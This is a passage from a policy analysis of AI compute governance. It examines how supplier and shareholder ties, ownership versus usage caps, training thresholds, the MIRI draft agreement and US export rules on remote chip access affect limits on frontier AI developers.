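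The arrangement has since grown. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027, but after that either can cancel with 90 days' notice.

SpaceX's position resembles that of Brim, which sold its capelin quota but kept an option to buy it back. If a cap counted only the chips a developer uses, the capacity SpaceX rents to Anthropic would count toward Anthropic's limit, and SpaceX could be well below its own. But SpaceX could be training on the same chips three months after giving notice, so a regulator would need to know the notice period as well as the current user.

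SpaceX also rents chips to Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) reports that Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. So a count of owned chips would understate even Google's access to compute.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers all own shares in it and sell models that compete with its own. Anthropic must pay them minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner report the figures below from Anthropic's filings for a share offering in October and November 2026.

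| Supplier | Minimum spending | Ownership limit | Further financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion, to 2033 | 14.99% | Up to $20 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion, to 2036 | 12% | Up to $15 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, to 2033 | – | – |

The ownership limits are terms in Anthropic's contracts, and each investor can waive its own limit. Amazon has already reached its limit in practice. It holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans that should have converted into shares but did not, because the conversion would have taken its stake above 12%. A cap that applied only to shares would not cover these loans.

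If Google owned the full 14.99% of Anthropic, all of Anthropic's compute would count as Google's under Alaska's 10-percent rule, and none of it would under Iceland's majority rule.

There is little evidence that any one supplier runs Anthropic. According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat or observer on the board. Anthropic can also move work between several kinds of chips and suppliers, whereas Kirby Elson, the Labrador fisherman, depended on just two fish-processing companies.

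The suppliers influence how fast Anthropic can grow. Amazon's further $15 billion arrives in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might put their own compute needs first. Anthropic also depends on them for sales, since 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

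Chip makers are becoming shareholders too. Forkast reports that AMD, a rival of Nvidia, is committing up to $5 billion in equity to Anthropic alongside two gigawatts of its chips. Under an October 2025 deal, OpenAI may instead become a shareholder in AMD. AMD granted it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as OpenAI installs AMD's chips.

OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies put Microsoft's stake at about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI has raised more money since, which has probably reduced Microsoft's share.

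SpaceX used a compute contract as a step toward buying a customer. In April 2026 it agreed to supply chips to Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and got an option to buy the company for $60 billion. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had dropped the option. A shareholder list that spring would have shown no link between the two companies, even though SpaceX supplied Cursor's compute and could buy it at a fixed price. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, as OpenAI noted in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026).

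Contracts for future compute are a poor guide to how much a developer has now. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites estimates of Anthropic's planned spending that range from at least $518 billion to $807 billion. The estimates differ partly because some include deals that Anthropic can cancel or capacity that suppliers may never deliver.

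### Counting owned chips or used chips

If a government had capped each company at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and had counted the chips each company owned, OpenAI and Anthropic would have been far below the cap. Google, which owned the equivalent of about five million, would have had to sell four-fifths of them. But Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, used only about 1.6 million. Most of the rest ran other Google services or served cloud customers.

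An ownership cap could also apply to a company like Oracle, which rents chips to OpenAI but trains no leading model of its own. If Oracle had to sell some of those chips, OpenAI could rent them from the buyer. The cap would break up the cloud business, which might be a reasonable aim for a competition authority. But OpenAI would have the same access to compute, so the cap would do nothing to contain a dangerous model.

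A cap on compute use would cover the developers, but applying it would require better data than outsiders have. These are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in thousands of H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range | Against a cap of 1,000 on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Over |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Over |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Probably over |
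| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Unclear |
| SpaceX's AI business | 615 | 551–700 | Under |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how each parent company divides its chips between its laboratory and its other businesses. Enforcing the cap would therefore depend on the companies' own reports, and a parent near the limit would have good reason to report training as another use.

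Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers already collect enough billing and technical data to estimate how much compute a customer has used and to distinguish large-scale training from other work. They want the duties placed on cloud providers to cover companies that use their own data centres too, so that a developer cannot avoid oversight by keeping its compute in-house.

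### Three limits on different quantities

Discussions of compute caps often mix up three limits:

- **A threshold on one training run** applies to the number of operations used to train a single model.
- **A cap on operations per period** applies to everything a developer computes in, say, a year.
- **A cap on hardware** applies to the chips a developer has at one time.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares operations to the distance a car travels. By that analogy, a hardware cap limits the car's top speed, an operations cap limits its yearly mileage, and a training threshold limits the length of one trip.

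The quantities are related:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity in use

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A developer with 1,000 of them running at 40% of capacity can complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, or 12 such runs a year. The three limits affect this developer very differently.

| Limit | Effect on the developer |
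|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations in one training run | None, because each run is a tenth of the threshold |
| 5 × 10²⁴ operations a year | It has to stop after five runs |
| 500 chips | It can still do six runs a year, each taking two months |

Only the first of these is common in law, usually as a trigger for extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then evaluate it and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it. Neither rule limits how many models a company may train. The law journal article recommends using such thresholds as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

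A cap on all operations would also cover answering users' questions. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. At most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A developer at its limit could protect its research by serving fewer customers, which is the opposite of what a safety regulator would want. It could also let a cloud company run its models for customers, and the regulator would have to decide whether to count those operations as the developer's or the cloud company's.

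### Who would face the proposed caps

Most of the published proposals limit a model or a cluster of chips. They rarely add up everything one company holds.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would face the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty from 2023 | Compute used to develop one AI system | Any developer |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Operations in one training run, with oversight of chip clusters | Anyone in a member country |
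| Networking limit | Number of chips that can work together | Whoever runs the cluster |
| Operations cap | Operations in a period | Each developer or researcher |
| Hardware cap | Chips that one party may own and use | Each developer or researcher |

The earliest proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban developing any AI system with more than a set amount of compute. The cap applies to each system rather than to a developer's total, so a company could train as many smaller systems as it liked.

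The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI smarter than humans, has proposed the most detailed agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China postpone such systems until people know how to make them safe, possibly for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit any above 10²⁴, as well as post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. It would cover clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s.

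Sixteen H100s running at 40% of capacity would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the training limit. The cluster threshold is therefore a fairly good way to find anyone who could soon break that limit.

A company could not get round MIRI's limit by dividing itself into affiliates, because a run of 10²⁵ operations would be illegal whoever did it. It would have to divide the run instead, for example by training a model with just under 10²⁴ operations and passing it to a second company to train further. The lower limit on post-training seems well suited to this problem, although a regulator would still have to detect a third company continuing the work. A limit on models therefore needs rules for when to count two training runs as one, much as a limit on companies needs rules about affiliates.

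*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a networking limit, which would restrict how many chips can connect to one another so that nobody could assemble enough of them for a very large training run. The limit would apply to owners and tenants alike because it would be built into the hardware. It is one of several options in the paper, and the co-authors disagree about which are desirable.

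The last two rows of the table are true per-holder caps. They come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who works at MIRI, wanted to know how such caps would affect research. As an illustration, he suggests a budget of 10²¹ operations a month, roughly what a single H100 can do at 40% of capacity. His hardware cap would restrict the chips a developer may "own and use". Taken literally, that wording could exempt both a developer that rents its chips and a company that only rents its chips out.

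### What caps would do to research

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to reach would take 10²⁴ three years later. A fixed cap would steadily lose its effect unless it also slowed the discovery of better algorithms.

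To test whether it would, Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Developers had used all of them in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or in earlier versions of these models. From the paper that introduced each innovation, he added up the operations its experiments used and recorded the hardware's computing speed. He then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

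About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied would have fit under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A hardware cap of eight H100 GPUs would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The two caps would have stopped different work. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took almost no operations because researchers only had to check that it ran efficiently, but it required the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A cap of eight chips would therefore have blocked ZeRO, though an operations cap would have allowed it. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations.

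The study probably understates how much compute researchers needed, because papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. It also covers only pretraining, and only methods that developers of open models had adopted. But researchers under a cap would economise, and could run smaller experiments, stop weak ones sooner or keep a few chips running for longer.

Barnett also compares each paper with the cap individually, whereas a per-holder cap would count everything a company does in the period. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for its V3 model, and would have had to fit all its work in any one period into a single budget. An operations cap could therefore be more restrictive than his figures suggest for large laboratories that run many experiments at once. It would affect independent researchers less, because each would have a separate budget,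 unless they worked for the same company.

The results may also change with time. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none, and the amount of hardware grew by a factor of about 2.1. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, but they would be far below what leading developers use. A cap of a million chips would hardly affect this kind of research.

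### Free and subsidised compute

Some governments give compute away or pay part of its price. The usual reason to limit how much each applicant can receive is to spread a public benefit, as with farm subsidies.

The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot since 2024, awards computing time to research projects that apply for it. The EU's AI Factories, built around public supercomputers, offer small companies free time in tiers. One tier allows up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 70 chips for a month. India's government covers up to 40% of the cost of compute for approved users. In 2025 it allocated 4,096 H100 chips to a single start-up, Sarvam AI, for six months, to build an Indian language model.

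A ceiling on each award does not stop one owner from applying through several companies. The EU's general definition of a small business keeps a large group from qualifying through a small subsidiary. It counts all the staff and turnover of companies under common control, and a proportional share for companies linked by a stake of 25% to 50%. But the definition only determines eligibility. Three tiny start-ups with the same owner could still count as a small business when added together, and each could collect a full award unless a separate rule prevented it.

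The right rule depends on the programme's purpose. A programme meant to help many researchers get started should count related applicants together. India wanted a national model that could compete with foreign ones, and dividing 4,096 chips among 40 applicants would have defeated that purpose.

### Whether to cap developers at all

Compute is easier to limit than most other inputs to AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that large data centres are hard to hide, that suppliers can refuse to provide chips, and that a few companies dominate chip production. There are also few developers to watch. The five in Epoch AI's table used about six million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of the world's total.

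MIRI argues for a strict limit on the grounds that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller will find the drawbacks of such a limit hard to accept. Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve, so a tight cap on its use of compute would quickly affect its customers.

A per-holder cap also leaves the total amount of AI compute unlimited, whereas a cap on fishing quota works within a fixed total catch. If a cap of one million H100s had forced OpenAI to give up 743,000, another developer could have rented them, and the world would have had one more company near the frontier. The cap would have limited the largest model that any one company could train, which is useful if danger rises with scale, but not how many companies trained models of that size.

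The level of a cap would also be hard to set. A cap of one million H100s would have been almost ten times what OpenAI used at the end of 2023, but just over half of what it used two years later. If a regulator updated its level only every few years, the cap would either have no effect or restrict developers drastically.

Critics also object that developers in countries outside an agreement would carry on. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter them. Epoch AI's figures give this some support, since Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. But Huawei had by then overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, so a coalition without China would control less of the supply each year.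 China's growing domestic supply also makes it harder for US export rules to limit compute by customer.

Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever runs them, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. A cap of a million chips would make that easier than a threshold of 16 chips, which would bring many university laboratories under supervision.

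The case for a per-holder cap is strongest when the aim is to stop one developer from getting so far ahead that rivals and governments can no longer check it. Growth in the world's total compute does not matter for that aim, and a cap set as a share of the total would not need constant revision. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute was about 9%. Google DeepMind's was about 8%, but its parent company owned a quarter and could have given the laboratory far more.

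## US export rules that limit compute by customer

The US government restricts access to AI chips partly based on who owns the customer, but only for customers abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries and companies, or to pass them on once they are abroad. These rules are the closest existing equivalent to an ownership-based limit on compute.

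US export rules work differently from a cap on domestic developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts customers because of where they or their owners are based, so an American developer can buy as many chips as it can pay for. Crossing a threshold usually triggers a licence requirement rather than forcing a company to give up chips. The duties also fall mainly on those who sell the chips or run the data centres, because BIS can stop an American supplier from shipping but cannot easily inspect a customer in Shanghai. A regulator of domestic developers could demand records from the developers themselves.

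### Country and company allocations

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Eighteen close allies could have obtained chips fairly freely, while most other countries would have had an allocation measured in total processing performance (TPP).

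A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 (989.5 × 16). The usual country allocation was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

Large companies could get separate allocations. In a hypothetical example from BIS, chips that a company bought under an ordinary licence would count toward the host country's allocation. If BIS then approved the company as a trusted operator in that country, the company would have its own allocation, and its chips would stop counting toward the country's. A country with several approved companies could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 chips.

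The owner of the chips had to apply for this approval. A developer that only rented chips would have used part of its cloud provider's allocation, not one of its own, and could have rented from several approved providers at once. The allocations therefore had the same weakness as a cap on owned fishing quota where leasing is legal.

Small buyers needed no licence. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exception that let each "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of a shipment, receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. If BIS had treated each subsidiary as a separate consignee, a group with ten subsidiaries could have imported about 17,000 H100s a year without a licence.

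Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and that month the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. As a result, nobody knows whether companies would have created subsidiaries to multiply their allocations.

### A reported limit for each Chinese customer

In early 2026, the press reported a US plan to let each Chinese customer buy up to 75,000 H200s, Nvidia chips with the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. The limit would have been a true per-holder cap, but its effect would have depended on who counted as one customer. A Chinese group buying through four subsidiaries could have obtained 300,000 chips if BIS treated them as four customers, but only 75,000 if it treated them as one.

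Under the conditions that BIS published in January 2026 for selling chips of this class to China, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the supplier ships to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If Nvidia ships a million H200s to American customers, it can ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. Like the total allowable catch in a fishery, this rule limits the total but not any one customer's share. If each customer were also limited to 75,000 chips, it would take at least seven customers to buy all 500,000.

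It is unclear whether the government ever adopted the plan. BIS could have written the figure into individual licences, which it does not publish.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that cannot receive specified US goods and technology without a licence. Until September 2025, the restrictions applied only to those named, so a listed company could buy through a new subsidiary until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noticed and added the subsidiary to the list.

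BIS (2025) published the Affiliates Rule that month to stop this. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that direct and indirect stakes count, and that exporters must add together the stakes of different listed owners.

Under the 50% rule, a chip distributor is restricted if three listed companies own 20%, 20% and 10% of it, even if they are rivals that never vote together. But the rule does not apply if one listed company owns 49%, appoints the chief executive and provides all the distributor's funding through loans.

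BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year on November 10, 2025, and later extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. In the meantime, the list again covers only the companies it names. The suspension does not affect the separate licence requirements for AI chips, which depend on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

In October 2023, BIS banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not expressly state whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre to train models for a Chinese company could be a sign of a prohibited military or weapons use, but it did not ban renting in general.

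National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies in China could not legally buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them elsewhere. It also reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest.

The import figures do not show how many of those chips served Chinese customers. American cloud companies also have data centres in the region, and smugglers may have moved some of the chips to China. Smuggling was already illegal, but the legality of renting was uncertain because the chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, the data centre operator still owned them, and the Chinese customer only used them remotely.

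The best-known case is Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Press reports say that US officials have investigated whether it helped Chinese companies get around the export rules. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiries had found no reason to think anyone had diverted the chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, adds that the government reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. The claims against Megaspeed are allegations, not findings that it broke the law.

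The link between Megaspeed and the new rule is also unproven. BIS (2026) named no company when it announced the rule in November 2026. It said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

### The threshold of 12 million TPP

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out and explains the remote-access rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule applies to restricted companies, meaning those headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and those whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran.

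A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Under the export rules, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability. For H100s, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

so a data centre crosses it with the 758th chip. The table gives National Law Review's figures for several kinds of hardware.

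| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold counts computing power instead of chips, so it does not loosen as chips get faster. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import in a year without a licence.

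Running at 40% of capacity, 758 H100s would take about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than a year to perform 10²⁵. A restricted company can therefore train a moderately large model, but not one of the largest, without anyone needing a licence under this threshold.

The rule covers data centres outside the United States. National Law Review concludes that it does not apply when a Chinese company rents a chip in Virginia, because the chip has not left the country. This is a large gap if the aim is to keep restricted companies from training advanced models, since the chips work equally well in either place. BIS may have less need for a licence rule in the United States, because the government can investigate data centres there directly.

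### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading its chips over several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.

A cloud company might rent 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Japan to one Chinese developer. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP. If the company runs the sites as one cloud, their combined 12.7 million TPP crosses the threshold and a supplier needs a licence. If it runs them separately, neither site crosses the threshold.

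The rule does not add up what a customer rents from unrelated data centres. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators and have 7,000 chips with about 111 million TPP, while every data centre stayed below 12 million. If the developer connected the chips so that they shared work, BIS might treat the data centres as linked, but the operators might not know about each other.

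Ten separate groups of chips are much less useful than one large group for training a single model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The separate groups are nearly as good for running copies of a finished model. The threshold is therefore a reasonable obstacle to large training runs but a poor limit on a company's total compute use. A per-holder cap would have to count all ten contracts together.

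### Whether customers count together

Law firms disagree about whether the 12 million TPP limit applies to each restricted company or to all of a data centre's restricted customers combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) both use the singular, describing access for "a Restricted Country-headquartered company". Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) uses the plural, referring to compute available to "covered entities".

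The two readings give different results for ordinary groups of customers.

| Restricted customers of one data centre | Limit for each company | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|
| One company renting 800 H100s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Four unrelated companies renting 300 each | No licence | Licence needed |
| Two subsidiaries of one parent renting 500 each | Depends on whether BIS adds them together | Licence needed |

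BIS's explanation uses both "an entity" and "companies", so it does not settle whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. The combined reading seems more likely, because the threshold describes how much a data centre provides, and the summary of the rule refers to data centres that supply significant volumes of compute to "companies". If each customer had a separate limit, a data centre could provide 700 H100s to each of a hundred restricted companies and never need a licence.

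There is a reasonable argument for the other reading. BIS says it wants to stop restricted companies from training advanced models, and four unrelated companies with 300 chips each do not pose the same threat as one company with 1,200. Even under that reading, BIS might count the two subsidiaries in the table together, because the rule covers compute provided "to or for" a company and both could be working for their parent.

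Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator will count all its restricted customers together. BIS is taking public comments for 60 days, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up compute among the main issues for comment.

### Whether ownership or control counts

Summaries of the rule also differ on which customers it restricts. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes customers "owned or controlled by" people or companies in a restricted country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) includes only customers ultimately owned by a company based in such a country.

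BIS's explanation refers to where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Ownership therefore matters because it identifies the parent, and control without ownership does not appear to trigger the licence requirement. The difference between ownership and control would affect several kinds of customer based in Singapore.

| Who owns or controls the customer | BIS's explanation | Jones Day's summary |
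|---|---|---|
| A company in China owns all of it | Restricted | Restricted |
| A company in China owns 30%, and a Japanese company owns 70% and runs it | Not restricted | Probably not restricted |
| A person in Shanghai owns all of it directly | Probably not restricted | Restricted |
| A company in China owns none of it but controls it through loans | Probably not restricted | Restricted |

Jones Day may have combined the trigger with the checks data centres must make on their customers. According to National Law Review, these checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. All four customers in the table would therefore have to disclose their Chinese connections, although only the first is clearly restricted.

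BIS says it wants the checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Suppose a Chinese developer turns its Singapore office into an independent company, and the founders, who live in China, own the shares themselves. The new company has no Chinese parent. A check would reveal the founders, but that alone would not make the company restricted. But if the company trained models for its old parent, the compute would be "for" a restricted company and the rule would apply.

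BIS can also notify a supplier that particular chips need a licence because of the risk that a data centre will use them in a restricted way. This gives BIS some of the flexibility of a de facto control test without requiring every exporter to judge who really runs a customer, but BIS has to find the suspicious customer first.

### Intermediaries and customer checks

The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Beijing. The start-up is not restricted, but the Beijing company is, so a supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a licence. Katten describes this as looking through the direct customer.

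The rule goes further than most limits on fishing quota or farm water because it also covers those who benefit from the resource through a service contract. It is hard to apply in some cases, such as when the start-up develops a model for general sale and makes a tenth of its sales in China. An exporter then has to decide whether the training was "for" those Chinese customers.

Chip suppliers have to show that they did not know of a prohibited use. BIS expects them to find out how the data centre checks its customers and to be able to hand over that information. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

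This presumption puts the burden of proof on the parties that have the contracts, as the FCC did with DISH's partners. A chip supplier loses the sale if it cannot find out who is renting the chips, even when nobody can prove what is being hidden.

Honest data centres may still struggle to comply. A data centre often rents capacity to a cloud company that rents it to someone else, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to ask about their customers' customers. A reseller may also refuse to tell the data centre who its customers are.

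The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre first serves Japanese companies and later rents more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

### Recommender systems and the 90-day transition

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping or social media site shows each user. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption covers only compute that a company uses exclusively for this purpose, requires a filing with BIS, and excludes systems that incorporate generative models.

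Exempting harmless uses makes sense, but this exemption depends on how the chips are being used at any given time. A company could use 2,000 H100s to recommend videos during the day and to train a language model at night, and the ownership checks would not detect the change. BIS would need usage records from the data centre, and even those might not clearly distinguish a large recommender from other models.

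Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, from November 19, 2026, to February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them. Those that miss the deadline may face "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

The threat of losing future chips matters most to a data centre that plans to expand. One that already has enough chips could keep serving its Chinese customers for several years, until the hardware is out of date. BIS can impose other penalties, but it may have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no US assets.

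### How much compute the rule affects

By Epoch AI's figures, the world had AI compute equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. It is uncertain how much of this restricted companies rent, and the rule covers only part of what they rent. The table uses invented assumptions to show how much an estimate depends on them.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute that restricted companies rent | 1% | 5% |
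| Part of this outside the United States | 50% | 90% |
| Part of the remainder in data centres above the threshold | 60% | 95% |
| Part of the remainder not exempt as recommender systems | 50% | 90% |
| H100 equivalents affected | 30,000 | 770,000 |

The high estimate is about 25 times the low one. Even the low estimate is 40 times the threshold, so the rule could greatly affect a few developers but have little effect on world supply. Both estimates cover the compute that would need a licence, not the compute that the restricted companies would lose. BIS will decide each application separately and has not said how many it expects to approve.

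If the government adopted the reported H200 plan, a Chinese company could buy 75,000 H200s and install them in China, but a data centre in Malaysia would need a licence to rent that company 758 H200s. One possible explanation is that a sale to China also needs a licence, so BIS can review both. The combination would still be odd, because chips in Malaysia are easier for the US government to monitor than chips in China.

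### The dispute over legal authority

BIS regulates exports of goods, software and technology, but whether renting out a chip counts as exporting any of these is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export rules, because the provider sends nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to remote access, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a new law.

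BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Its best argument is that the rule regulates chips, which are clearly goods. The US has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with them. The export rules also treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, which can require its own licence.

The argument is strong for new shipments, since BIS can refuse to let a chip leave the country if it objects to the chip's intended use. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought legally years ago and has not moved. If only the user changes, the licence requirement comes close to regulating the service itself.

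BIS's claim about its 2023 rule is harder to defend. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that the rule already prohibited unlicensed exports of chips to a data centre whose main user, judged by a 50% test, was a restricted company. Suppose a Chinese company uses 250 of a data centre's 400 H100s. Those 250 chips total about 4 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but they make up 62.5% of the data centre. On BIS's reading, whoever exported the chips without a licence may have broken the law.

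A company that read BIS's earlier advice would have had little reason to expect this. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past arrangements "contestable". An American court might ask what companies could have known at the time, as the Danish court did in the Kjeldsen case.

The claim could also make the 90-day transition less effective. A data centre that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about customers it already serves, and BIS may consider the earlier shipments illegal. Some operators may instead drop those customers quietly or say nothing. BIS would have learned more about who rents chips if it had promised not to punish operators who came forward by the deadline.

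The government was divided over the rule, according to WilmerHale. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, unusual wording for an agency to use about its own regulation. That does not affect whether the rule is legal, but officials who did not want it may be slower to enforce it.

### Licences for countries where chips go missing

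The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement. Two identical data centres in Malaysia can therefore face different rules if only one has a parent company in California. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

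An exemption based on the parent company gives a data centre in Malaysia a reason to seek an American parent, whereas companies that want to avoid a limit usually try to hide their parent. An American parent would make it easier for the data centre to obtain chips, but not to serve Chinese customers above the limit, because the exemption does not remove the threshold for renting to restricted companies.

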